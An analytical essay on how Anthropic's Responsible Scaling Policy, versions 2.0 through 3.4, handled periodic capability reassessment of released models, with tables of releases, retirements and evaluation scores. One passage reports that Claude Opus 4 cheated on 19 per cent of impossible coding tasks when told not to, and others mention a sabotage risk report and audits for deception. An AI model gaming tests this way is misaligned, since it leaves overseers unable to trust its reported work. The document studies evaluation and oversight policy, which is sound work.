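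Stein-Perlman wrote that six months seemed "fine for now" but that he would become uncomfortable once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster. At that point he would want evaluations of the final model before release, not an assurance that a round of evaluations in the past six months had found enough margin. He acknowledged that testing before every release delays the product and gives a company a reason to rush the tests.

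A rule could also respond to particular advances in elicitation without waiting for a set date. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team (*Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, 2024), agreed in a forum comment that evaluators should use the best scaffolding they have, but did not think the problem was "that bad", partly because a policy could take account of it. A company could, for example, set a threshold for a model's ability to correct its own mistakes. In the hypothetical ten-step job, where the scaffold lets the model retry a failed step, such a threshold might identify in January a model that stood to gain a lot by July. It would be less useful than a scheduled reassessment against a technique that nobody had foreseen.

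In its announcement, Anthropic said the more general lesson of the first year was that it needed more flexible policies and had to track its own compliance better. Another commenter there asked why more flexibility was necessary, when a year's experience should have taught Anthropic more about the risk. The commenter later withdrew some of the criticism but still thought the link between test results and consequences had become weaker. Anthropic would presumably answer that it had learned how quickly specific test methods go out of date. That is a decent reason to leave the choice of tests open, but it doesn't apply to the schedule, because a deadline still works when the tests change.

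### Whether "routinely" sets a deadline

Stein-Perlman's main complaint about the time rule was about the word "routinely". As he read the rule, Anthropic would occasionally check whether six months had passed since the last comprehensive assessment and, if so, run another. Anthropic had not said how often it would check. He thought Anthropic would do better to commit to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

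Hubinger, who had worked on the update, replied that he could not see the difference because he thought the policy already required an assessment at least every six months. His reply is good evidence of what people involved in the update intended, but it is not an official interpretation, and he states on his forum profile that his comments do not represent Anthropic's positions.

Stein-Perlman replied with an example. If "routinely" means every two months, Anthropic might do a preliminary assessment at five and a half months, find that neither condition applies, and not check again until seven and a half months. If the full round then takes a month, the new result arrives eight and a half months after the old one. He invited Hubinger to state the six-month commitment directly.

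Stein-Perlman's example is consistent with the word "routinely", but it doesn't account for another sentence in section 3. Anthropic wrote that the testing and the decision based on it "should ideally be concluded within about a month" of the model reaching the "notably more capable" standard. A model meets the calendar condition at six months whether or not anyone checks, so the month begins then. The full round should therefore be over at about seven months, before the late check in the example. This makes Hubinger's reading better. But because the sentence includes both "ideally" and "about", it would be hard to say that a company that finished at eight and a half months had broken a commitment.

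A third participant in the discussion thought Anthropic had made the change to set when testing starts instead of when it ends. This participant read the 2023 rule as measuring from the end of one assessment to the end of the next, and presumed that this had caused the three-day delay. They considered the new rule very reasonable, but thought that under it nobody could quite say Anthropic would complete an assessment at least every six months. They also agreed that "routinely", read literally, might allow testing to start late, which they considered an unfortunate side effect of the drafting.

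This third view fits the text best. A comprehensive assessment becomes necessary at six months, and the following month is for carrying it out. The results could therefore be up to seven months old, compared with three months under the stricter way of counting in the 2023 rule. Anthropic did not specify whether the six months run from the start or the end of the previous round. If that round took a month, the two possible due dates for the next one would be a month apart.

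Stein-Perlman accepted that Anthropic surely intended no more than six months. He was more concerned that, when comparing companies, he could not tell readers that Anthropic had clearly committed to that limit. He also wanted the policy to pass what he called the LeCun test, named after the AI researcher Yann LeCun. A policy passes if it would be sufficient if another lab adopted it. A company less interested in testing could choose the loosest reading of the wording, whatever Anthropic's staff had meant.

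### One clock for the company or one for each model?

A larger ambiguity, which that discussion did not address, is whether the six months run separately for each model or once for the whole company. Anthropic wrote that the preliminary assessment compares a model with "the last model that underwent a comprehensive assessment". This could mean the last model of any kind that Anthropic assessed, in which case assessing a new model restarts the six months for every older model. Alternatively, each released model may have its own six-month period, and Anthropic compares the model, equipped with today's tools, to the same model as it was when last assessed.

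Suppose Anthropic completes comprehensive assessments of three successively stronger models in one year, model A on 1 January, model B on 1 May and model C on 1 September, and keeps all three on sale. Each interval runs from the completion of the last assessment. Under the 2023 rule, re-tests finish on the day they are due. Under version 2.0, they start on that day and take a month. Where Anthropic can choose which model to re-test, it chooses the newest.

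| Rule | Re-tests due that year | Age of model A's latest result on 31 December |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 rule, separate count for each model | A on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October; B on 1 August and 1 November; C on 1 December | 3 months |
| 2023 rule, single count | A on 1 April; B on 1 August; C on 1 December | 9 months |
| Version 2.0, a clock for each model | A on 1 July; B on 1 November | 5 months |
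| Version 2.0, one company clock | None | 12 months |

If one clock covers the whole company, each new assessment resets it after four months, so the six-month limit is never reached. If Anthropic keeps to that pace, it never has to re-test a released model, and it can keep selling model A for years based on the January result. In this example, the choice between the two readings matters much more than the change from three months to six.

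Only a comprehensive assessment, not a release, restarts the company clock. If model B had only twice model A's Effective Compute, it would meet neither condition on 1 May, so Anthropic could release it without a comprehensive assessment. The clock would keep running from 1 January and expire on 1 July, when, on either reading, Anthropic would have to assess a model.

Read literally, the phrase "the last model" favours a single clock. So does the requirement to forecast results up to the "next expected round" of testing, which sounds like one schedule for everything. Stein-Perlman and Hubinger both wrote of "a comprehensive assessment" every six months, not an assessment of each model, although neither was discussing this point. The case for separate clocks rests on the mention of existing models and on the purpose of the calendar condition, because better prompts and scaffolds improve model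 A in the months after January whether or not Anthropic has tested model B in the meantime.

The literal reading also has strange results. Once six months have passed, every model on sale counts as "notably more capable" than the last one assessed, including small old models that score far worse on everything. Anthropic almost certainly did not mean to put them all through the full round, and the words "as needed" may be there to avoid it. If the last model assessed was small, a larger model already on sale might exceed it by 5x in Effective Compute and need a new assessment at once, even though the larger model had not changed. If the larger model exceeded it by only 3x, assessing the small model would restart the six-month clock for both.

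On balance, the wording supports a single clock, though separate clocks would better serve the purpose. A single clock is defensible as long as the latest model assessed is the strongest in every dangerous field and is safely below the thresholds, but section 3 has no provision that ends the company clock once that model has crossed a threshold.

When the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic's procedure was to follow the judgment of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive and aim to clarify the wording in the next update. Either of them could therefore have chosen the single clock without publishing the decision before that update.

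### Versions 2.1 and 2.2

The next two updates did not clarify it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), effective from 31 March 2025, keeps version 2.0's text for the preliminary and comprehensive assessments, including "routinely", "as needed", "the last model" and "ideally". The footnotes to these passages have new numbers but the same wording, and the steps for the capability decision are now a numbered list. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), effective from 14 May 2025, has the same text again. Anthropic's policy page links to a marked-up comparison for version 2.2 but not for version 2.1, so readers have to compare versions 2.0 and 2.1 themselves.

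Stein-Perlman had publicly criticised the word "routinely" months before version 2.1 appeared. Anthropic may have kept it because, like Hubinger, it considered the meaning clear.

Version 2.1 did change the thresholds that an assessment had to cover. Anthropic added a threshold for substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes and split the AI research threshold into a lower one for automating an entry-level researcher's work and a higher one for dramatically accelerating AI progress. A new threshold triggers neither the compute condition nor the calendar condition, so Anthropic did not have to reassess existing models when it introduced these. For the weapons threshold this made little difference at the time, since a model that could not significantly help a novice was unlikely to be of much use to a state programme. Version 2.2 mainly narrowed the kinds of insider threat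 that ASL-3 security had to withstand.

In all three versions, Anthropic said routine testing was meant to ensure that ASL-2 safeguards remained appropriate. A model with ASL-3 safeguards needed a follow-up assessment against the next thresholds, under the procedures in section 3. That assessment was to happen alongside the upgrade and had no repeat interval of its own, so it is less clear that the six-month rule applied to an ASL-3 model after its release than to a model under ASL-2.

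## Did the six-month clause lead to released models being tested again?

There is little public evidence that the six-month clause led Anthropic to test released models again. Versions 2.0 to 2.2 of the policy applied from 15 October 2024 to 24 February 2026, and Anthropic released new models every few months in that time. No entry from that period on Anthropic's policy updates page reports a new capability assessment of a model already on sale. Anthropic did run older models on some new tests, but mainly for comparison with newer ones. It may also have retested released models without publishing the results, which the policy allowed.

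### Nine releases in sixteen months

The intervals in the table run from one release month to another, because a release is usually the best public evidence of when an assessment ended. In a range, the lower figure assumes that every earlier release except Claude Opus 4.1 had a comprehensive assessment. The higher figure assumes that only the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 had one. "Open" marks points that the table leaves undecided.

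| Release | Date | Comprehensive assessment | Part of the "notably more capable" test cited | Months since the previous assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | Ambiguous | Full protocol "not triggered" | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Yes | None in the account of the release decision | 4 to 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Yes for Opus 4 | Open | 3 |
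| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | Neither part met | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Open | Open | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | Open | Open | 1 to 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Probably | Open | 1 to 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Open | Open | 3 to 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | Open | Open | 0 to 9 |

Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet a week after version 2.0 took effect, and its account of the testing is hard to reconcile with the new rule. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* describes "comprehensive safety evaluations" conducted before release. Anthropic tested the model's knowledge of CBRN subjects, had people probe it by hand, and gave it hacking challenges and software engineering tasks. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes also tested it jointly, as NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude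 3.5 Sonnet* describes. Yet the addendum also states that the upgraded Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku "did not trigger the full evaluation protocol" in the RSP.

Anthropic probably used "comprehensive" in its ordinary sense and regarded the tests as voluntary. But version 2.0 would have required a comprehensive assessment after six months without one, regardless of how much the model had improved. The statement is therefore correct only if Anthropic had finished such an assessment after about 22 April 2024. The tests of Claude 3 Opus were probably too old, but the June tests of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have been recent enough, as would the late round mentioned in Anthropic's self-review. In October 2024 Anthropic cited overviews of both Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its past capability assessments, which suggests that it counted the June tests. Alternatively, it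 may have checked only the fourfold condition, which it had cited in June.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a full assessment. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the Frontier Red Team, which tests for dangerous capabilities, wrote a Capability Report. The Alignment Stress-Testing team criticised it over several rounds, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. Anthropic's stated reason for the assessment was that the RSP requires comprehensive evaluations before frontier models are released. Anthropic did not mention the fourfold condition or the six months in this explanation, so the release itself seems to have triggered the assessment.

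Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers a similarly wide range of tests, including trials with human participants and probing by weapons experts. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would give ASL-3 levels of help with biological weapons, and released it with ASL-3 safeguards.

There is less evidence on the later releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a wide range of safety and alignment evaluations. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* includes automated biological tests for both ASL-3 and ASL-4, although the model is smaller than Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic refers to evaluations "mandated by our Responsible Scaling Policy", which suggests a comprehensive assessment was due. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is dated 17 February, a week before version 3.0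 replaced the six-month rule.

### How Anthropic applied the test to Claude Opus 4.1

Claude Opus 4.1 is the clearest example of how Anthropic used the two-part test, because it was a small update that came less than three months after Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), published on 5 August, restated both conditions and concluded that the policy did not require new RSP evaluations because Opus 4.1 met neither condition relative to Opus 4.

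Anthropic could check the six-month condition from dates alone, and it gave no further explanation. The fourfold condition is harder to check because Anthropic published no estimate of Opus 4.1's Effective Compute and relied on test scores that it described as incremental improvements. Converting such scores into Effective Compute requires knowing how much the scores of comparable models rise with training compute, and the addendum does not include that information.

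Anthropic then reported automated tests it had run voluntarily to track progress and check its safety assumptions. It ran no trials with human participants, no sessions with outside experts and no new tests with government partners. It also left out a survey on internal use of the model and one of its two suites of AI research tasks, along with most "saturated" tests, on which recent models already score too high for the results to be informative.

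| Test | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Threshold given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard software problems from SWE-bench Verified, solved out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 | 21 |
| Best score on a reinforcement-learning task | 0.625 | 0.425 | 0.9 |
| Average best speed-up of language-model training | 2.993x | 2.837x | 4x |
| Best speed-up of low-level code | 72.65x | 58.47x | Not stated |
| Creative biology | 0.47 | 0.48 | Not stated |
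| First long-form virology task | 0.84 | 0.86 | Not stated |
| Second long-form virology task | 0.72 | 0.67 | Not stated |
| Public hacking challenges, solved out of 35 | 16 | 18 | No formal cyber threshold |

These results support Anthropic's view that little had changed, but they are too noisy to measure a small change. Opus 4.1 did worse than Opus 4 on five of the six AI research tasks and had a mixed result on the sixth. Anthropic described the model's autonomy scores as slightly lower in a few cases, although the reinforcement-learning score fell by about a third. A small update is unlikely to have reduced the model's ability by a third, so much of the difference is probably due to chance.

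The hacking result has a similar weakness. Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts. A model that succeeds on 2 per cent of independent attempts has about a 45 per cent chance of being credited with the challenge (1 − 0.98^30). A few such challenges could move the total by two between runs, even if the model and its tools stayed the same. Repeating these tests could therefore miss a modest gain from a better scaffold, or show one that wasn't there.

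Anthropic did not have to run a comprehensive assessment of Opus 4.1. But the fourfold condition is based on automated tests, so Anthropic needed some results before it could say that the condition was not met. At least part of the testing it called voluntary was therefore the kind of evidence that the preliminary assessment required. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the whole system card and RSP testing process was optional (thezvi, in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*), which is right about a comprehensive assessment but not about all of the testing.

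This case does not show whether Anthropic counted the six months for the company as a whole or separately for each model. A new model has no earlier assessment of its own, so Anthropic would compare it with the last model assessed either way. What Anthropic did that month about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose own six months were just ending, would be better evidence. Anthropic did not discuss this in the addendum, but it had no particular reason to, since the addendum was about a different model.

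### Did new releases keep the company clock from running out?

If Anthropic used a single six-month clock for all its models, and every release in the table except Opus 4.1 reset it, the longest interval was four months. The six-month condition would then never have applied, and Anthropic would never have had to test a released model again.

The outcome is less certain if the tests for some releases did not count as comprehensive assessments. Suppose the June 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted but the October tests of its upgrade did not. The six months then ended in December 2024, and the extra month within which Anthropic was ideally meant to finish testing ended in January 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, but it had tested six successive versions of the model throughout training, so it may have done much of the work before the deadline. If the late round in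 the 2024 self-review was a comprehensive assessment completed in September, there was no overrun.

The six-month period may also have nearly run out in November 2025. Opus 4.1 did not restart it, because Anthropic did not give that model a comprehensive assessment. If Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not have one either, the six months since Opus 4 ended in November, the month Anthropic released Opus 4.5. The policy would then have required a comprehensive assessment even if Opus 4.5 had less than four times the Effective Compute, and the evaluations of Opus 4.5 could have met that requirement. The nine-month interval before Opus 4.6 is possible only if those evaluations did not count as a comprehensive assessment, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of them as mandated by the policy.

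On this reading, frequent releases made the six-month clause almost irrelevant to older models. There is no sign that Anthropic timed its releases to have this effect, and it had obvious commercial reasons to release new models often. The clause would have mattered more if the company had gone seven or eight months without a new model. Anthropic would then have needed to run a comprehensive assessment anyway, and its strongest released model would have been the natural one to test.

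### Which models outlasted their own six months?

If each model had its own six-month clock, Anthropic would have had to run many re-tests. The next table shows when each older model was released and when Anthropic withdrew it, or planned to withdraw it, from its API, which developers use to run the models in their own software. Retirement dates may have differed on other companies' platforms.

| Model | Released | API retirement | Months in service | First re-test due with separate clocks |
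|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 | At once, when version 2.0 took effect |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 | At once, when version 2.0 took effect |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | October 2025 (planned) | 16 | December 2024 |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | October 2025 (planned) | 12 | April 2025 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | 19 February 2026 | 16 | April 2025 |
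| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 15 June 2026 (planned) | 13 | November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | After 14 April 2026 | About 11 or more | November 2025 |

The date for Claude 3 Opus comes from Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, and the planned dates for both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page. The remaining dates come from later editions of that page. Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku on the same day, retired Claude 3 Haiku two months later, and gave notice for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in April 2026.

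All eight models stayed in service for more than six months after their release tests. For some of them, a full reassessment would have been wasted effort. In October 2024, Claude 3 Haiku solved 7.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, while the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49 per cent. A better scaffold was unlikely to make Haiku the most dangerous model on sale, and Anthropic could reasonably have excluded it under the words "as needed". It is doubtful that the six-month rule applied to Opus 4, because Anthropic had already given it ASL-3 safeguards.

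The case for re-testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much stronger. In February 2025 Anthropic judged it far enough from the ASL-3 thresholds, but some results were close. In one trial, participants had up to 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic's own employees scored 27 per cent on average without a model and 57 per cent with a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that had no safeguards. For external participants, the averages were 24 and 50 per cent.

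Anthropic calculated an improvement of about 2.1 times in each group. Its threat analysis treated anything up to 2.8 times as acceptable and 5 times or more as a significant additional risk. The measured improvement would have had to be about a third larger to exceed the acceptable range. Every plan still contained critical mistakes, and a written plan is much easier to produce than a weapon. However, the model scored 69.7 per cent on an automated virology task. Anthropic would rule out ASL-3 capability below 50 per cent and infer it above 80 per cent, so this score was inconclusive.

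Anthropic also wrote that its next model had a substantial probability of needing ASL-3 safeguards. Three months later, it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed them. Customers could still use Claude 3.7 Sonnet for about nine more months. Anthropic had released that model under the ASL-2 standard but said it was strengthening those protections with targeted classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests or answers.

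After May 2025, Anthropic could no longer infer from its strongest model's results that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below the threshold. With a separate six-month period for each model, a full assessment of Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have been due in August 2025. With a single period for the whole company, the assessment of Opus 4 postponed this reassessment, even though Opus 4's result had made it more useful.

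### Older models as baselines

Anthropic's system cards often list an older model's score beside the new model's, and some of these scores come from tests run after the older model's release. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic described SWE-bench Verified as new to its testing suite and gave scores of 22.2 per cent for Claude 3 Opus, which had been on sale for seven months, and 33.4 per cent for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic presented this as a product comparison, but it was also a re-test of a relevant skill, because Anthropic later used the benchmark's hardest problems to test for dangerous autonomy.

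On its internal coding evaluation, by contrast, Anthropic reported the same scores for both older models as it had in June, probably copied from the earlier addendum. An old model's appearance in a new table therefore doesn't show that anyone tested it again.

The card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the most extensive set of baselines. Anthropic compared the model with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released four months earlier, on tests of biology, autonomy and hacking. It judged the two comparable in the weapons-planning trial, on a multiple-choice virology test and on a set of questions about biological weapons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 13 of 23 easy hacking challenges and 4 of 13 medium ones, while the older model solved 11 and 2. Anthropic had expanded its biological tests for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the older model's scores probably came from new runs, though Anthropic did not date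 them.

In the Opus 4.1 addendum, Anthropic used Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 as baselines, and at least some of their runs were certainly new. Anthropic used an updated automated auditor to conduct 1,160 simulated conversations with each of the three models, and scored them for behaviour such as deception and cooperation with misuse. This re-tested two released models with an improved method, but it measured how they tend to behave, whereas the six-month clause was about what models are able to do.

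Anthropic also corrected some earlier results in that addendum, and corrected the original card a month later. In May it had reported that Opus 4 cheated on 5 per cent of a set of impossible coding tasks when told not to. The corrected figure was 19 per cent. For Sonnet 4 the figure fell from 10 to 7 per cent. These figures too describe behaviour and played no part in the capability thresholds, but the Opus 4 correction shows that revisiting a published result can reveal an error of almost a factor of four.

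Another correction did concern a dangerous capability. Anthropic found that the May card had given wrong scores on two of the five criteria in a test of whether a model could evade DNA order screening, and it published corrected scores for all the models shown. It did not say it had rerun the test, and its wording suggests an error in presenting the results, so this is probably best classed as re-analysis. This correction is the closest the addendum comes to revising a capability finding for a released model.

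### Why a baseline is weaker evidence than a reassessment

Anthropic includes older models as baselines to show how much a new model has improved, whereas a comprehensive assessment has to show how far a model is from a threshold. A baseline may contain useful evidence of how far the older model is from a threshold, but nobody has to draw that conclusion or take responsibility for it. Anthropic doesn't write a new Capability Report for the older model, and the chief executive doesn't make a new decision about it.

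The tests may also suit the newer model better. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic studied failed attempts to refine its prompts, and let the model reason at length before answering, which the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not been trained to do. In the biological tests, Anthropic also used best-of-N sampling, one of the techniques missing from some earlier evaluations. It labelled the older model's results on two biological tests "with elicitation", so that model probably had some of the same help. For the hacking tests, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a new tool for managing several terminal sessions at once. If the older model solved its 11 and 2 challenges before that tool existed, those results are weak evidence of what someone could have done with the older model in February 2025.

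Test conditions can change a model's score considerably. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate on a set of computer-use tasks rose from 14.9 to 22 per cent when Anthropic improved the prompt and allowed 50 steps instead of 15. Using the lower figure as a baseline for a later model would understate what Anthropic already knew the older model could do.

Baselines usually leave out the most expensive tests as well. Anthropic didn't repeat the weapons-planning trials even on the final version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It checked that this version's automated scores fell within the range of the earlier version that participants had used. This check is reasonable for two versions of one model, tested at about the same time with similar tools. It would be less convincing for a released model six months later, because a person with better tools might get much more help from the model than the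 old trial showed.

A baseline can be enough to reassess an old model if it shows that the model, run with current tools, does worse on every dangerous task than a new model that has passed a full assessment. The February 2025 results for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet come fairly close to this. They are less reassuring after May, when the strongest model was no longer safely below the threshold.

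### What Anthropic had to publish

The six-month clause did not require Anthropic to publish the results of a re-test. In version 2.2, Anthropic committed to releasing summaries of its Capability Reports "when we deploy a model", and in practice it published them in its system cards. A comprehensive assessment of a released model would also have produced a Capability Report, but no deployment would have followed, so Anthropic could have kept the report internal without breaking this commitment. It had separately promised to publish its plans for current and future assessments, and expected to post updates at least every six to twelve months.

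The published summaries are less complete than the internal reports. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic gave its decision-makers the highest score that any version of the model had achieved on each test, but the public card mostly gives the final version's scores. Anthropic also withheld some CBRN results and thresholds as too sensitive. An outsider comparing a later re-test with the original assessment would therefore not have the figures on which Anthropic based its decision.

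At the end of the Opus 4.1 addendum, Anthropic wrote that it was committed to regular safety testing "both pre- and post-deployment" and was working with outside partners on both. It gave no examples of post-deployment tests. In 2026, Anthropic still described the RSP evaluations on its transparency hub as a way to assess models "before we release them". The lack of a published re-test doesn't show that Anthropic did none, though. It may have run Claude 3.7 Sonnet through a full set of tests in August 2025 and found nothing it thought worth announcing.

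Under version 2.2, Anthropic also committed to reviewing and re-approving its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year. Counted from the release of Opus 4, the first review was due by May 2026, but Anthropic replaced the policy in February. The review would have considered whether the protections still worked, not whether the model had become more capable.

### The Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6

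On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic published a Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had concluded that the model did not cross the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgment than it would like.

When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic had therefore promised to write such a report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This promise went further than the policy required, since the policy called for an affirmative case about the risks of misaligned goals only once a model had crossed the threshold.

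The promise depended on capability and set no time limit. A new model could require a report within weeks if it was strong enough. The promise covered only future models, so a year of better scaffolds and prompts for Opus 4.5 would not require one.

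## What replaced the six-month clause in 2026?

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, commits Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models. Anthropic must analyse each model's risks for every report, but it may use test results of any age and doesn't have to run new evaluations after a set time.

### From testing to publishing

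Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) omits the "notably more capable" standard and the preliminary and comprehensive assessments built around it. It also omits the fourfold Effective Compute trigger, the aim of finishing the assessment work within about a month, and the minimum requirements for elicitation. Its introduction has no equivalent of Anthropic's promise, in the introduction to version 2.2, to "regularly measure the capability of our models".

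A Risk Report sets out the risks of Anthropic's systems and the company's reasons for continuing to develop and deploy them. For each model in scope, Anthropic documents its evaluations of capabilities and alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend), their results, and the safeguards. It then analyses the risk each threat still poses with those safeguards in place, and discusses whether any of its capability thresholds have been crossed. Anthropic must also explain why the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report.

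System cards accompany new models, but each Risk Report is due within six months of the last, whether or not Anthropic has released a model in the meantime. This removes the biggest ambiguity in the old clause, which was whether each model had its own six-month deadline. Under version 3.0, every report must include each public model that Anthropic has not withdrawn.

The interval is also easier to check, because anyone can see when Anthropic publishes a report, while outsiders could not tell when a comprehensive assessment had started or finished. The lower figure in "every 3-6 months" could be a minimum spacing, but it is more likely part of a planning range, since nothing in the policy suggests that Anthropic would be wrong to publish early.

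### New tests or old results?

The closest thing to a testing requirement in version 3.0 is a promise to "conduct the assessments above with respect to each in-scope model". The assessments named in that part of the policy are a "threat-specific risk assessment" and an "overall risk assessment". Both are forms of analysis, so the promise does not clearly require Anthropic to run evaluations again for every report. Evaluations appear in a separate list of factual information that the report must "document", which can include a test Anthropic ran a year ago.

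Two other passages give some support to the stricter reading. Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, but it does not say that it will do so for each model or before each report. It also writes in the introduction that Risk Reports will describe the safety profile of its models "at the time of publication", which an old result may no longer reflect.

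In the hypothetical ten-step job, a Risk Report published in July could give the January score, mention that scaffolds have improved, and conclude that the risk is still acceptable. That report would include all the required contents without establishing whether the model now passes the 50 per cent mark. Anthropic says it intends its reports to be "direct, candid, and informative", which counts against leaving this gap unmentioned, but it could meet that standard by admitting that it doesn't know, without running the test again.

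The required review of earlier reports doesn't fill this gap, because Anthropic doesn't have to say whether an old capability result still seems reasonable in light of new information. It does have to answer that question about its decisions to use certain models internally between reports. It must also discuss noteworthy changes in its safeguards and any missed goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety improvements.

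Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, "with appropriate justification for any such groupings". As with baseline scores, this works less well once the strongest model has crossed a threshold. If every model in the group has the stronger safeguards, a shared finding may overstate the risk of the older ones, which does little harm. But Anthropic needs a separate finding for each model that still has lighter safeguards. The policy does not define "similar" or specify what would justify a grouping.

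Version 3.0 is therefore best read as requiring re-analysis at regular intervals and leaving re-testing to Anthropic's judgment. Stating the date of each evaluation and the elicitation methods used in it would help readers distinguish re-analysis from re-testing, without requiring extra tests.

### Updates between reports

Anthropic also promised to publish updates between Risk Reports in two situations. If it publicly releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any in the latest report, it must discuss, in a system card or elsewhere, how the new model affects the report's analysis. If it finds that a model used inside the company poses significant risks beyond those of its public models, it must publish a similar discussion within 30 days of the finding, but it has no deadline for making the finding.

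Neither of these depends on elapsed time. The first applies only when Anthropic deploys a model, so it would not cover a better scaffold for a model already on sale. A new product built around an old model probably wouldn't trigger it either, even if the product made the model much more useful for dangerous work. Customers could use the July scaffold for months before the next report had to cover it.

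The rule for internal models is better suited to this problem because it depends on what Anthropic learns about a model. If researchers gave an existing internal model better tools and concluded that it now posed greater risks, the 30-day period would begin. Version 1.0 had a comparable provision for released models in step (2d), and version 2.2 let the Responsible Scaling Officer order a comprehensive assessment at any time. Version 3.0 has no equivalent of either provision, though Anthropic can still test a released model whenever it likes.

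### Changes in versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic kept the interval of three to six months in every later version, but changed which models a report has to cover and which ones require an update between reports. The table compares three versions.

| Rule | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public models in a report | All those deployed at publication | As in 3.0 | All those deployed on the coverage date |
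| Internal models in a report | Those with significant risks beyond those of public models | Those with significant risks beyond those of models in a prior Risk Report | Those with misalignment or automated research risks significantly above those of models in a prior Risk Report |
| Public release that needs an update | Significantly more capable than any model in the latest report | As in 3.0 | Significantly more capable than all models whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed |
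| Internal model that needs an update | Any that is in scope for a report | As in 3.0, with the new scope | One whose misalignment or automated research risks significantly exceed those of all publicly analysed models |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) changed when Risk Reports must cover an internal model again. Under version 3.0, an internal model stayed in scope for as long as it was significantly riskier than the public ones. Under version 3.1, Anthropic compares it with models in a prior Risk Report, which include the internal model itself once a report has covered it. Read literally, the new wording means the model can drop out of the next report, even if staff are using it more widely and with better tools. Anthropic kept one exception for internal models that carry out large-scale, fully autonomous research, which every report must include.

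Anthropic described version 3.1 as two minor updates, to the research threshold and its freedom to pause, and smaller edits for style and clarity. It did not mention the new comparison for internal models. It may have wanted to avoid repeating an analysis it had already published, but the case for repeating it is the same for internal models as for public ones.

According to Anthropic's summary, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over outside review and did not change the timing rules. In version 3.3, Anthropic refined the rule on updates between reports. The current wording, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), probably dates from version 3.3, since the changelog lists no later change to the rule.

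Under version 3.0, Anthropic compared a new public release with the models in the latest Risk Report. It now compares the release with every model whose relevant risks it has analysed in public, including in a system card. Suppose a gain of 20 points on a capability index counts as significant (Anthropic gives no figure), and the strongest model in the latest report scores 100. Anthropic releases a model that scores 112, with a system card that analyses its risks, and later releases one that scores 124. The second release needs an update under version 3.0 because it is 24 points above the reported model, but not under version 3.4, because it is only 12 points above the first release.

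A series of modest improvements can therefore add up to a large one without requiring an update. Version 2.0 had prevented this by moving its baseline only after a comprehensive assessment. The change may matter little in practice, because Anthropic has usually published a system card with each new model. The new wording also avoids some needless updates. Under version 3.0, once Anthropic had analysed a model that scored 124, it would have needed another update for every later release at the same level until the next Risk Report.

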